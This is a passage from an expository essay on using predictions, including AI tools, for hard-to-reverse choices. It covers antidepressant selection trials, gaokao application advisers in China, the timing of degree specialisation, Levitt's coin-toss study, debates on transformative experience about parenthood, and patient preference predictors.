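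The title of Simon's editorial claims that patient preferences beat biomarkers. The trial did not compare the two, but Simon's practical argument is sound. Asking about preferences is inexpensive and doesn't delay treatment, so *k* in the decision rule is close to zero and even a modest benefit justifies asking.

Cipriani told ConsultantLive, a medical news site, that separating the effect of the predictions from the effect of asking about preferences would take a much larger trial with a different design, such as a factorial one. In a factorial trial, one group would get the predictions, one would be asked about preferences, one would get both and one would get neither. The team is designing a double-blind study. Until there are results, the most likely explanation for why fewer patients dropped out because of side effects is that they used already known average differences between drugs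 to avoid the effects they particularly disliked.

### SMART-D and the limits of a high AUC

A second trial, SMART-D, tested whether measurements of the brain and behaviour could predict which of two drugs would work. In *A precision medicine trial of bupropion and sertraline for major depressive disorder*, Zhukovsky, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) first used data from an older study to build a model for each drug. The models predict who will respond, meaning that their symptoms fall by at least half. The bupropion model uses a brain scan and two measures from a game about rewards. The sertraline model uses the scan, a test of attention, the severity of the depression, a personality score and whether the person has a job.

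Researchers often judge such models by their *AUC*, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who responded than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The bupropion model reached 0.86 and the sertraline model 0.66.

These figures come from *cross-validation*, in which researchers test a model on patients they left out while fitting it. For bupropion, Zhukovsky and colleagues had 36 patients. They fitted the model to 35, predicted the result for the remaining one, and repeated this until they had left out each patient once. But earlier analyses of the same study had picked out the three measurements because they were associated with response to bupropion. Leaving out one patient at a time can't correct for that, so 0.86 was probably too high.

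The researchers then recruited 48 new patients, classified each as having a positive or negative marker for each drug, and randomly assigned them to a drug that matched their markers or one that didn't. Neither the patients nor their psychiatrists knew which drug they were taking. Of the 47 who completed at least a week, 16 of the 26 on a matched drug responded (61.5%), as did 14 of the 21 on a mismatched one (66.7%).

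The trial was so small that matching could still be quite useful, or harmful. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 33 percentage points in favour of the mismatched drug to 22 points in favour of the matched one. The result makes a very large benefit unlikely, though, which matters because the funders hoped to double the number of people who respond to their first treatment.

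Only 26 of the trial's 47 patients help show whether the markers can guide the choice between the two drugs, because the other 21 had markers that favoured neither. Fourteen of those 21 had positive markers for both drugs, so either drug counted as a match, and seven had negative markers for both, so either counted as a mismatch. Subtracting these 21 from the published counts shows that 6 of the 12 patients given the drug their markers favoured responded, compared with 11 of the 14 given the other drug. These results give no sign that the markers identify the better drug, though the groups are too small to show that they favour the worse one.

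Patients with no positive marker improved less than those with one or two, whichever drug they took. Of the patients with no positive marker, 3 of 7 responded (43%), compared with 10 of 14 (71%) of those with two. Zhukovsky and colleagues call this a boost in response of about 67%, but it compares different kinds of patient, and the markers didn't raise anyone's chances. The difference in response rates was not statistically significant, although the difference in how fast symptoms fell was.

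### Predicting recovery is not choosing a drug

A model can be fairly good at predicting who will get better and still be useless for choosing a drug. Suppose half of all patients have a job, and 70% of them respond to drug A and 70% to drug B. Of those without a job, 40% respond to either drug. A model that uses only employment has an AUC of 0.65 for each drug, but it can't help anyone choose, because the two drugs have the same response rate in each group. Employment had the largest weight in SMART-D's sertraline model.

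Researchers call a feature *prognostic* if it predicts how a patient will do in general and *predictive* if it shows which treatment will help them more. *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models that covered two or more treatments and found that most did not formally separate prognostic from predictive features. AUCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, but the highest were concentrated in small studies that used brain data and never tested the model on outside patients. In the largest study, with 77,226 patients, the AUC for predicting whether people would stay on a drug was only 0.63 to 0.66. Seven of the 19 teams tested their models on outside data, generally with more modest results.

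Only one of the models could rank drugs for an individual patient. Its developers trained it on pooled trials with 9,042 participants, and it had an AUC of 0.65 on patients outside the training data. In a simulation, following its recommendations raised the remission rate from 44% to 54%. That would be a substantial improvement, but the simulation relies on assumptions about what would have happened to each patient on a drug they never took. SMART-D shows why such a model should be tested in a randomized trial before doctors rely on it.

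### Genetic tests for antidepressants

Genetic (pharmacogenetic) tests for antidepressants work much like the DPYD test, mostly looking for variants in liver enzymes that break the drug down. They are a weaker guide than the HLA-B\*57:01 test because a person can have the right amount of an antidepressant in their blood and still be depressed.

PRIME Care tested this approach with 1,944 US veterans, half of whom had their results sent to their doctors at the start. In the trial's main report, from 2022, doctors who had the results prescribed fewer drugs that the test warned against. Their patients had slightly higher remission rates over the 24 weeks, but the difference was no longer significant by the end.

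In a more recent trial, the timing was reversed. *A large trial of genotype-guided antidepressant prescribing finds no early benefit* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that genetic guidance did not improve symptoms after three months, but that more of the guided patients were in remission after six months. A lasting reduction in side effects could produce a late benefit, because more people would stay in treatment long enough to recover. But since the benefit faded in one trial and came late in the other, the effect on depression is probably small.

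In *Precision medicine for depression*, Mulsant, Kim and colleagues (2026) reused PRIME Care's data to predict which of 1,307 patients who had not responded after four weeks would respond by week 12. The chance of responding was about 40% in the group with the best prospects and 11% in the group with the worst. Patients were more likely to respond if they had already improved somewhat, were in better physical health, did not have post-traumatic stress disorder and had genetic results available. The resulting tool would mark 77% of these patients as candidates for a change of treatment.

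The tool needs testing on other patients. Like most of the models above, it doesn't show whether switching drugs would help, because a patient with an 11% chance of responding may have poor prospects on every drug. It is still useful to know after four weeks that waiting eight more will probably achieve little.

### Ordering the trials and shortening them

Doctors can also reduce the harm from a bad choice by noticing it sooner. Rkman and colleagues reviewed seven randomized trials, with 3,683 participants, of treatment plans that set dates for measuring symptoms and rules for what to do if they have not improved. Such a rule might be to raise the dose at week four and change the drug at week eight. In most of the trials, patients on these plans recovered faster or more often than patients in usual care. The patients and doctors knew who was following a plan, and some plans included extra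 support, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement. But most of these plans did not require anyone to know in advance which drug would work.

MDedge, a medical news site, similarly concludes from STAR*D that the particular drug matters less than following a rational plan. Xu and colleagues disagree, because suicidal thoughts differed between the two add-on drugs. Whichever view is right, someone needs to check on the patient in the first weeks of any new drug, since no model described here can identify the people it will endanger.

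An assistant can already help decide which antidepressant to try first. It can ask which side effects the person most wants to avoid, rank the drugs that often cause them lower, and leave out any that would be medically unsafe. A wrong ranking usually does limited harm because the person can try a lower-ranked drug later, although people who give up after one failure won't. Even a weak prediction is therefore worth using if it is cheap and doesn't delay treatment. A brain scan would have to improve the prediction much more than SMART-D's markers did to justify its cost.

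Ruling out a drug because a model predicts it won't work is much harder to defend. In SMART-D, three of the seven patients with negative markers for both drugs responded anyway, so a warning against both would have been wrong for them. Researchers have not yet shown in a randomized trial that a model can tell which patients will recover on sertraline and which need bupropion. If someone asks which antidepressant will work for them, an honest assistant has to say it doesn't know, then suggest one to start with and a date for deciding whether it has helped.

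## Choosing a degree course with an AI tool

A student may need a year to realise that a degree course doesn't suit them, whereas someone who starts the wrong antidepressant usually finds out within a couple of months. By then, changing course can mean losing that year, or it can be impossible. The choice is especially hard to undo in China, where most students apply to university with their marks in a national entrance exam, the *gaokao*, and choose both a university and a subject before attending any lectures.

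In 2026, 12.9 million candidates registered for the exam, according to Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). They have to choose quickly. In 2025, applicants in Guangdong province had just under five days to submit their main list (Shenzhen Education Bureau, 2025). Nobody can exchange their place after admission, Chen (2026) explains in *2026高考咨询Q&A*, a set of answers to applicants' questions. Some students can change subject after they arrive, under rules that each university sets in its admission charter.

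### What goes in and what comes out

Applicants rank dozens of choices, each a group of majors at one university. The provincial authority works down from the highest marks and sends each applicant's file once per round to the first group on their list that still has room. Chen explains that if the university rejects the file, perhaps because the applicant fails a medical requirement, their remaining choices no longer count and they have to wait for leftover places or the next round. Applicants can also agree to let a university reassign them within a group, which may put them on a course they never chose.

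Families therefore want a list that mixes ambitious, realistic and safe choices, and many have paid consultants to draw one up. Ban Jun (2026), in *1290万考生，命运交给AI的第一个夏天*, reports that high-end individual advice costs 12,999 to 18,999 yuan. Free AI tools now offer much of the same service. The best known is Quark, an Alibaba app that added a language model built for university applications in June 2025. People's Daily Overseas Edition (2025), in *AI报志愿,能否算出“最优解”?*, reports that the model draws on a database of more than 2,900 universities and nearly 1,600 majors, and was trained on tens of thousands of examples of human consultants' reasoning.

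The student enters their province, exam subjects, marks and provincial rank, along with any preferences about cities, subjects or careers. The tool returns a list in three tiers, with admission trends, descriptions of the majors and career advice. Alibaba's 2026 reports are 15 to 40 pages long.

Quark counted more than 160 million uses of its gaokao services in the seven years to 2025, and Ban Jun reports that Alibaba issued nearly 13 million AI application reports in 2025. In early June 2026, Alibaba launched another adviser in its Qwen app, and Tencent and Baidu launched rival services. *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026) cites the market research firm iiMedia, which expected such tools to have more than 92 million users that year. That is seven times the number of candidates, so the users must include many parents and other relatives. The firm also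 found that 78.4% of candidates had used AI to search for universities or draft a list. *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges* (Prothero, 2026) describes a survey of more than 5,000 American high school students, about half of whom were using AI to help them choose a college.

### Errors and warnings

In June 2026, reporters from Southern Metropolis Daily, a Guangdong newspaper, tested several apps by posing as a student with 640 points who wanted to study computing. Their report, *很多人“AI一键生成高考志愿”，专家紧急提醒* (2026), describes one app that suggested Peking University as an ambitious choice and put the chance of admission at 41%. A score of 640 had ranked 6,295th in the province the year before, when the university's cut-off was 105th. Another app listed 616 as the previous year's lowest successful mark for computing at South China University of Technology, but the university's website listed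 635.

The error about Peking University is more embarrassing, but it would do less harm. The authority skips a choice that is out of reach and moves to the next, so the student wastes one line of a long list. The other error could leave a student without a place in that round. For example, a student with 620 points might put the course at the bottom of the list as a safe choice and miss it by 15 points. The faulty apps the newspaper named were small, and Quark was not among them. But only a few of the popular chatbots the reporters tried reminded users to check the official figures.

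A year earlier, Li, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *AI填高考志愿，靠谱吗？*, had asked several tools to recommend nine universities for the same candidate, and only two of the nine matched. Different lists can all be reasonable, so the disagreement doesn't prove that any of them was bad. A parent in Shanxi province reported a clearer error, in which an AI tool ranked a score of 590 between 5,000th and 6,000th when it had ranked about 10,000th the previous year. People's Daily Overseas Edition quotes one user who was rejected by their AI-recommended safe choice, and another whose tool missed a cut in their preferred university's intake.

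Li Qing, who runs admissions at Beijing University of Chemical Technology, also warns in CCTV News's *用AI报高考志愿靠谱吗？* (2026) that a tool may recommend a course the university has stopped offering. It also tends to favour whatever gets the most exposure online and to make false exclusions by overlooking obscure subjects, even one the student likes.

Even an accurate tool may become less accurate once everyone uses it. Beijing News's *高考志愿填报莫过度迷信AI* (2026) argues that if students with the same marks get the same advice, they will all apply to the same courses, making last year's safe choices risky this year. Alibaba responds that its advice differs between students with identical marks. Neither side has published measurements. Since the number of places doesn't depend on the advice, crowding on some courses should leave others easier to get into than the tools predict, which would benefit students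 who research courses themselves.

Officials have warned about particular products and about relying on AI too much, but they have not rejected the technology. The Ministry of Education's free service, Sunshine, also makes AI recommendations, and the ministry upgraded it in June 2026. Twelve days later, the ministry warned that every phone app using the Sunshine name was fake, as Yan (2026) reports in *教育部提醒：防范假冒“阳光高考”等APP或小程序*. Guangdong's exam authority told applicants not to trust offers of precise guidance based on big data, and a Shanxi admissions official said that AI should remain a tool.

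All these tests and complaints concern whether the tools get their facts right. Nobody seems to have published a study of how students fared after taking the tools' advice. Such a study would have to compare them with similar students who chose without AI, and find out who got better places, who later changed subject or dropped out, and who liked what they studied. The usage figures don't show any of this, because students request a report before they find out whether its advice was good.

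### Two predictions in one report

The report predicts whether a university will admit the student. When it recommends a subject as a good fit, it is also making a prediction, usually without giving a number.

Developers can check the admission forecasts within weeks. They can take everyone whom the tool gave an 80% chance at a course and count how many had marks above that year's cut-off. If only 60% did, the forecasts were too high, and the developers have a year to correct them. Unlike with penicillin labels or song recommendations, they can also check options that were never tried, in this case courses that the student never listed. For example, if the tool left out a course because it predicted that a student ranked 6,000th would not get in, and the cut-off turned out to be 8,000th, the published figure shows that the prediction was wrong.

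A developer who wanted to check whether students liked the courses the tool recommended in June 2026 would have to wait until they had spent at least a year or two on them, and by then the company would probably have replaced the model. Each student also takes only one course out of thousands, so nobody can say whether the tool's second choice, or any other course, would have suited them better. The degree may also change what students value, so they may judge the course by different tastes from those they had when they applied.

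Data on graduates help only a little in predicting whether a course will suit an applicant. Zhang reports that the ministry's service uses employment records and surveys that follow graduates. These can show that a course leads to jobs, or that most people who took it were content. But most of those people chose the course themselves, so they may be quite unlike an applicant who had never considered it until a tool suggested it.

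The two predictions also start from very different information. A provincial rank is exact and nearly decides admission, but the tool may have only one sentence about the student's tastes. People's Daily Overseas Edition describes a student in Tianjin who typed that she had 588 points, liked work that involved dealing with people and wanted to live in a major city. The tool recommended education, law and management, and she said she felt less confused. The suggestions are reasonable, but many students like dealing with people, and some of them would hate studying contract law.

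Ban Jun reports that Alibaba's Qwen adviser takes account of interests, career plans and personality type, so two students with the same marks and subjects get entirely different lists of recommendations. A tool that picked at random would also produce different lists. To establish that the differences are useful, Alibaba would have to show that students do better with their own list than with someone else's.

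A student may read the "90%" admission chance beside a course as a rating of the whole recommendation. Suppose that figure is correct, but the chance that the course will suit the student could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The chance of both getting in and being suited is then between 27% and 63%. Improving the admission estimate from 90% to 95% shifts that result by at most 3.5 percentage points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from whether the course will suit the student, and the report gives no figure for that. An honest report would include the admission chance as a number and a note that the tool has no record of predicting who will like a subject.

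Chen Zhiwen, who advises the ministry on exams, tells applicants in CCTV's *用AI填报志愿靠谱吗？* (2026) that nobody can know them better than they know themselves. That is a good reason to distrust a tool's guess, but it doesn't make the student's own guess reliable. An eighteen-year-old may know their own character well without knowing what an accountant's work involves. Schools do not teach most of the 1,600 majors, so few applicants have any experience to judge them by.

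The tools can still help a great deal by showing students more options, without predicting what anyone will enjoy. *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He Huifeng, 2026) includes an interview with Zhang Qi, a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who couldn't afford a consultant and used several chatbots to advise his son. The family had previously known only about universities near their home in Shanxi. The chatbots showed them what the son's marks could get him across the country, including in Shenzhen, where he had dreamed of studying.

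### What a later choice is worth

If students learn what suits them largely by studying it, those who choose later should choose better. English students traditionally apply to study one subject, while Scottish students usually take several before they specialise. Malamud (2009), in *Discovering One's Talent*, used this difference to test whether university teaches people about their own tastes and talents as well as giving them skills.

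The test counts how many graduates go into work unrelated to their degree. Scottish students specialise later, so they have spent less time on their final subject and give up fewer skills by leaving it, which should make them more likely to switch. But they have also tried other subjects before settling on it, so it should suit them better and give them less reason to leave. If university mainly taught skills, the first effect would be larger, and Scottish graduates would switch more often than English ones.

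The Scottish students switched less. Malamud concludes that being better matched to their subjects more than made up for having fewer specialised skills to keep them in their field. The result is informative because a smaller investment in one subject would, by itself, have made them switch more. *Early and late matching to career* (2009), a post on a blog about market design, takes the study as evidence that markets can produce worse matches when they make people commit early.

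The data are old, since they come from university records for 1972 to 1993 and a 1980 survey of graduates, according to the abstract of the published version. Students were also not randomly assigned to a country. According to *Academic Specialization Time and Career Switches*, the two groups had similar educational backgrounds and entered much the same labour market. But Scottish honours degrees usually take four years instead of three, and Scottish pupils study a wider range of subjects at school. Either difference could have affected their later careers. An unrelated job is also only a rough sign of a bad match, because a historian who goes into banking may have loved studying history.

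In *Breadth vs. Depth*, a second paper on the same graduates, Malamud found that people who switched to unrelated work earned less at first, but their wages grew faster and caught up after several years. This suggests that a wrong choice reduced earnings only temporarily, at least for British graduates of that generation. The study found less evidence that switching reduced earnings more for the English than for the Scots, although its model predicts this. Wages also don't measure the years a student spends on a subject they dislike.

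### Levitt's coin tosses

A student who already dislikes a course instead has to decide whether to leave. The economist Steven Levitt studied decisions of this kind in *Heads or Tails* (2021). He set up a website that offered to toss a virtual coin for people struggling with a choice, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. The toss determined whether they were advised to make the change or keep things as they were. Participants tossed more than 20,000 coins and answered surveys two and six months later.

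Comparing those who changed with those who didn't would prove little, since people may find it easier to make a change when their lives are already going well. The coin solves this problem because chance alone decides who gets which instruction. Many ignored it, but those it told to change were more likely to do so. Suppose the instruction raises the share who change by 10 percentage points, and the group that received it ends up 0.2 points happier on average. If the coin affects happiness only through the decision, then each person who changed because of it gained about 2 points. (These figures are invented to show the method.)

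For important decisions, people whose coin landed on making a change were happier six months later than people whose coin landed on not making one. Someone who lets a coin decide presumably considers the two options about equal, so if such people judged correctly on average, the result of the toss shouldn't have mattered. Levitt infers that people may be too cautious about big changes.

The participants selected themselves, however. They had heard of the website, many of them through Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast, and were unsure enough to toss a coin over the decision. The result doesn't apply to people who know they have good reasons to stay. Not everyone answered the later surveys, and people who had made a change and were pleased with it may have been more likely to reply. Six months is also a short time to judge a change of career.

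Levitt's study is more relevant to leaving a degree course than to choosing one. A student a year into an engineering degree knows what engineering is like, just as someone thinking of quitting a job knows what the job is like. If that student can't decide whether to transfer, Levitt's result is a mild reason to do it. It doesn't show that school leavers should pick bolder courses, since they haven't experienced any of the options, and accepting a university place in China is much harder to undo than a coin-tosser's decision to move house.

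### Making the commitment smaller

An assistant can look for ways to reduce the size of the commitment before trying to predict which subject the student will like.

Suppose a student is choosing between courses A and B. There is a 60% chance that A suits them and, independently, a 50% chance that B does. A course that suits them is worth 100 and one that doesn't is worth nothing. The table compares ways of choosing, again with invented numbers.

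| Arrangement | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Commit to A now | 60 |
| Start A, with a 30% chance of permission to transfer to B | 63.6 |
| Try some lectures and exercises in A, then commit | 69 |
| Start A, with a guaranteed right to transfer to B | 72 |
| Take a broad first year, then choose | 75 |
| Commit after a perfect prediction | 80 |

The trial lectures put the student off A in 60% of the cases where it wouldn't suit them and in 10% of the cases where it would. A student who is put off takes B. A transfer subtracts 20 points because the student loses a year. The broad first year subtracts 5 because the student starts specialised work later, but it lets them find out whether each course suits them. It adds 15 of the 20 points that a perfect prediction would add, and no tool comes close to a perfect prediction. As with the quasi-option value of the cottage, the gain comes from learning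 something before the final commitment. On these numbers, the student should choose a university with a broad first year even if it is worse in other ways by less than 15 points.

Trial lectures are the easiest of these to arrange, and students have time for them between the exam and the results. In 2026, the exam began on 7 June and Guangdong published its results on 24 June, which left about two weeks with no revision to do and no list to submit. During that time, an assistant could find recorded first-year lectures in four or five subjects, including one the student has never heard of. It should add some exercises, because an entertaining lecturer can make almost any subject seem attractive for an hour, while proofs or case summaries are closer to the work the student will do for four years. One dull lecture shouldn't be enough to rule out a subject.

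Many Chinese universities admit students to a broad group of related subjects and assign them to a specific major later. CCTV News advises applicants to read the rules for this in each university's admission charter, along with its policy on changing majors. An assistant can read fifty charters in a few minutes and put these rules at the top of its report, ahead of its guesses about what the student will enjoy. It should check how broad the first year is, since a shared year for all engineers doesn't help someone who is torn between engineering and history. It should also find out whether the student or the university chooses the major. If the university allocates places by first-year marks, a student who finds the right subject may not have the marks to get in.

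The same applies to a transfer clause. In the table, a guaranteed right to transfer adds 12 points, while a 30% chance of permission adds less than 4. A clause that limits transfers to students with excellent marks may be worth less than its average success rate suggests, because the students who most need to leave a subject are often doing badly in it.

Some applicants have little reason to keep their options open. If a student has spent years programming for pleasure and has a 95% chance of being suited to computing, committing at once is worth 95 in this example. A broad first year would raise the chance of ending up on a suitable course to 97.5%, but its drawbacks would reduce its value to 92.5. This student should apply for computing, and the assistant can move on to forecasting admission.

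## Parenthood, and treatment for patients who cannot speak

Nobody can become a parent for a year to see whether it suits them, whereas a student who dislikes a degree course can leave it, though at some loss. Someone who keeps postponing the decision to have children may also become too old to have them. Because either choice can be permanent, a reliable prediction would be more useful here than in any of the earlier cases. Some philosophers argue that no such prediction is possible, even with AI.

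A patient in a coma can't try treatments and report back, or say what they want. Somebody has to work out what the patient would have chosen, so the question is how to do that well.

### Why parenthood resists prediction

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, makes the best-known case against predicting one's own life as a parent. Paul considers people who decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like, and compares them to Mary, from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the science of colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She can't know what red looks like until she leaves, so she can't know whether seeing it will delight or frighten her.

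An experience is *epistemically transformative* if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it. It is *personally transformative* if it changes what they care about. Tasting Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, for the first time teaches people something new but rarely changes what they care about. Paul argues that having a first child usually does both.

In decision theory, people should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total. Prospective parents can't do this, in Paul's view, because they don't know the values. Rules designed for ignorance don't help either. One cautious rule, for example, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but that requires knowing how bad the outcomes are. Paul concludes that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a child based on what they think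 it will be like. They may have other good reasons, and Paul doesn't say that either choice is wrong.

Some critics reply that people can learn a good deal beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's argument that helping to bring up a much younger sibling gives at least some evidence about parenthood. Paul answers that someone with enough experience of that kind may already have gone through the transformation. This narrows Paul's claim. An eldest daughter who largely raised her brothers may know what she is choosing, though her partner, an only child, does not.

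### Learning the odds from other parents

People can also know that an experience is good or bad without knowing how it feels. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, point out that someone who has never been tortured can still rationally turn down an offer of a couple of dollars to undergo it. They also imagine a "Mystery Closet" at a funfair. Thousands of customers have gone in, and all of them greatly valued the experience, which was new to every one of them. A newcomer has excellent reason to enter, despite having no idea what is inside.

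Parents disagree more than those customers, but we can still estimate probabilities from their mixed testimony. *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action* (Pettigrew, 2017) shows how to use these probabilities in an example about applying to adopt a child. Suppose that 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. If the application is certain to succeed, its expected value is 1 + 1.8 − 3.6, or −0.8. If remaining childless is worth 0, not applying has a slightly higher expected value.

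But a small change would reverse that advice. If the unhappiest parents put their experience at −9 instead of −12, the total would be +0.1, and testimony is too vague to tell −9 from −12. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, explains that the numbers economists call utilities have no natural zero or unit, much like temperatures. To convert another person's utilities into your own, you would need two outcomes whose values you could match across both scales, and Villiger doubts that such outcomes exist. Asking parents to rate their experience from 1 to 7 is easier, but one parent's "liked" may be another's "rather liked", and an experience can be valuable for reasons other than how much someone likes it.

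A model that distinguished only roughly between people could still help. Suppose it warned 60% of those who would be unhappy as parents and 20% of those who would be glad. On Pettigrew's figures, if everyone without a warning adopted and everyone with one stayed childless, the average would be +0.8, compared with −0.8 if everyone adopted and 0 if nobody did. These rates are invented, and measuring real ones would mean following people for many years after the prediction.

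The research that Paul reviewed in 2015 provides little basis for such a model. One analysis found that no group of parents, whether defined by income, education, marital status or similar categories, reported better emotional well-being than people without children. Another study found higher life satisfaction among fathers but not mothers. Researchers couldn't randomly assign people to have children, so some of these differences may have existed before they became parents. Paul also noted that nobody had identified the traits that predict who will gain from parenthood.

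Paul does concede that if you had a perfect physical duplicate who became a parent and told you what value to assign to the experience, you could use decision theory after all. Paul sets this aside as science fiction. But if a duplicate's report would be enough, then testimony can convey how good an experience is, and the remaining question is how much to trust parents who only partly resemble you. That is a question about accuracy, which researchers could in principle test.

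The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that people can't check this resemblance. As Pettigrew explains it, statistics about parents in general don't give someone knowledge to act on when the stakes are high, because that person may belong to a group with very different odds, such as adoptive parents or parents with less family support. The same objection would apply to a doctor considering a treatment that cured 98% of the patients in a trial, since the doctor's own patient might also belong to an unusual group. Pettigrew uses this example to show that the problem isn't limited to transformative experiences. Doctors rightly want better evidence, but they still treat patients without it.

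Paul's deeper objection is that a decision based on statistics no longer belongs to the person who makes it. Imagine Anne, who has always believed that a child would make her miserable, but has one because the data show that most people are happier as parents. Even if the data are right, this seems a bizarre way to decide. Pettigrew replies that someone who consults such data is using other people's experiences as evidence of what they themselves will value, not obeying the majority as they would be if they took their moral views from a poll.

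That seems right, but it doesn't mean Anne should go by the average. People who dread parenthood may find it harder than most, so a good model would take her dread into account. Paul (2019) grants that telling people which option will make them happier can help them pick it, though it doesn't help them understand what it is like. So the two sides agree on more than it seems. The blog post *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) goes further, arguing that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child.

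### Villiger's case against AI advice

Villiger argues that an AI that knew a person well, rather than relying on averages, would not overcome Paul's problem, even if it were free of bias and drew correct conclusions from whatever data existed.

Suppose the AI reads someone's diary and messages and counts how many baby videos they watch. To predict from that count whether parenthood would suit them, the AI also needs a generalization, such as that people who watch more baby videos get more from parenthood, and it can learn this only from other people. The personal data then only place the person in a narrower group.

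The AI could instead learn a rule from the user's life alone, for example that they have always got more out of the things they wrote about most warmly. But that rule comes from holidays, jobs and films, and there is no reason to assume it extends to an experience unlike anything they have known. An AI's prediction therefore rests either on how other people valued parenthood or on how the user valued other things. Villiger asks which the user should follow if the two disagree.

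The AI also can't work out the answer from people's choices, as a streaming service does with films. If prospective parents don't know which option is better for them, their choices don't reveal it. Villiger also considers a *digital twin*, a language model trained on someone's personal data, which could simulate becoming a parent and then talk to them about it. The twin would only imitate a parent, and Villiger sees no reason to think it would help more than talking to a real parent who used to be much like the user. No simulation could predict which child they would have, either.

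The dilemma is less damaging than it looks, because many good predictions rest on other people's experience. The genetic test for abacavir is based only on how other patients reacted, and doctors trust it because a trial showed that it works. If an AI's forecasts about parenthood matched what people reported years later, it would matter little whose lives the data came from. Pettigrew and Dougherty and colleagues make the better case that prediction can improve the odds, although nobody has yet shown by how much.

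Villiger's second argument is stronger, and it applies even to accurate predictions. Parenthood may change what a person values, so an AI that foresaw this would have to report two sets of values, and the person would have to decide how much each should count.

Suppose someone now values life as a parent at 3 and life without children at 5. If they have a child, they will come to value parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 2. If they don't, their values will stay the same. Either way, they will be glad of their choice afterwards. A perfect AI could tell them all of this without settling which to choose. If their future values count for a share *w* of the decision and their present values for the rest, parenthood is worth 3 + 5*w* and childlessness is worth 5, so parenthood is better only when *w* is above 0.4. Whether *w* should be 0.3 or 0.6 is an ethical question that more data won't answer.

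Pettigrew has since proposed a way of combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that this treats a future self like a stranger whose interests one must weigh, and that comparing values across selves may not be possible. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* raises the further difficulty that the risk in such a choice may be part of what makes it worthwhile. A method that measures how much people value certain outcomes would miss this.

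The choice of *w* does not always matter, though. If an AI could show that having a child would be the worse choice by both someone's present values and the ones they would acquire, no weighting would favour parenthood. Villiger is therefore right that AI can't settle a choice in which old and new values conflict, but wrong that it can't help with transformative choices in general.

Small steps can also reduce how much people have to predict. Parenthood has no equivalent of living together before marriage, but people can try some parts of it. A couple who look after a friend's baby for a fortnight may well learn how they cope with broken sleep and how they treat each other after five nights of it, though they won't learn what it is like to love their own child.

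### Predicting for patients who cannot answer

When injury, illness or dementia leaves adults unable to make medical decisions, a relative usually decides for them. In many countries the relative has to use *substituted judgment*, which *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes as making the decision the patient would have made. If nobody knows what the patient would have decided, the relative aims to serve the patient's best interests. Written instructions could avoid the guesswork, but *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people leave none, and that the instructions people do leave often don't cover the situation that arises.

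Relatives are not very good at predicting which treatment a patient would want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), citing a 2006 review, reports that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even when they are close to the patient. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls them no more reliable than chance. The two statements conflict if "chance" means a coin toss, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But relatives who beat a coin toss can still do worse than someone who knows nothing about the patient. If 70% of patients would refuse a certain treatment, answering "refuse" every time would be right 70% of the time.

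A *patient preference predictor* uses this fact systematically. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed one in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes their proposal to survey large numbers of people about which treatments they would want in various imagined situations, and to record their age, sex, education, religion, health, general values and relevant experiences. A statistical model would then compare an incapacitated patient with the people surveyed and estimate how likely the patient is to want a particular treatment. Rid and Wendler expected it to do at least as well as relatives for an average person.

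In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version that would also draw on the patient's emails, blog posts and social media. A language model trained further on this material would simulate the patient's answers.

Both kinds of predictor face Villiger's dilemma, because they too rely on other people's preferences or on what the patient said about other things. They are still much easier to defend than an AI that tells people whether to have children. An unconscious patient can't explore the options, so the learning lost to a prediction, *S* in the decision rule, is zero. The patient can't make the decision either, so the only alternative is a prediction by a relative, who may be exhausted and frightened. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out that relatives often find the responsibility very stressful.

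Accuracy of 70% would be a poor reason to overrule a prospective parent who has thought about the decision for years, but it could still make a model useful as a second opinion alongside a relative who is right 68% of the time. Suppose the relative and the model each answer yes or no, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree in 57% of cases and be right in 83% of those. When they disagree, the model will be right only 52% of the time, so its answer should hardly change anyone's mind. It is better then to look for more evidence, for instance by phoning an old friend or reading the patient's letters. In practice, the relative and the model will make some of the same mistakes, so they will be right less than 83% of the time when they agree.

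### How well the predictors work

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* describes the first proof of concept for a predictor based on machine learning. Researchers trained three models on survey data from 1,811 older Swiss people. One used only demographic facts, another used information that hospitals are likely to have on record, and the third added more detail about personal preferences. Comparing the models can show how much each extra layer of information improves the prediction. If the demographic model did nearly as well as the personal one, there would be little reason to collect personal data such as emails.

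People could also train their own stand-in while they are still well. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) built a prototype and had 15 people teach it to represent them in decisions about future care. They report 86.7% agreement with the agent, which corresponds to 13 of the 15 people. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 96%, so the result doesn't show that the agent is better than a relative. It is also easier to agree with an answer the agent has already given than to reach the same answer independently.

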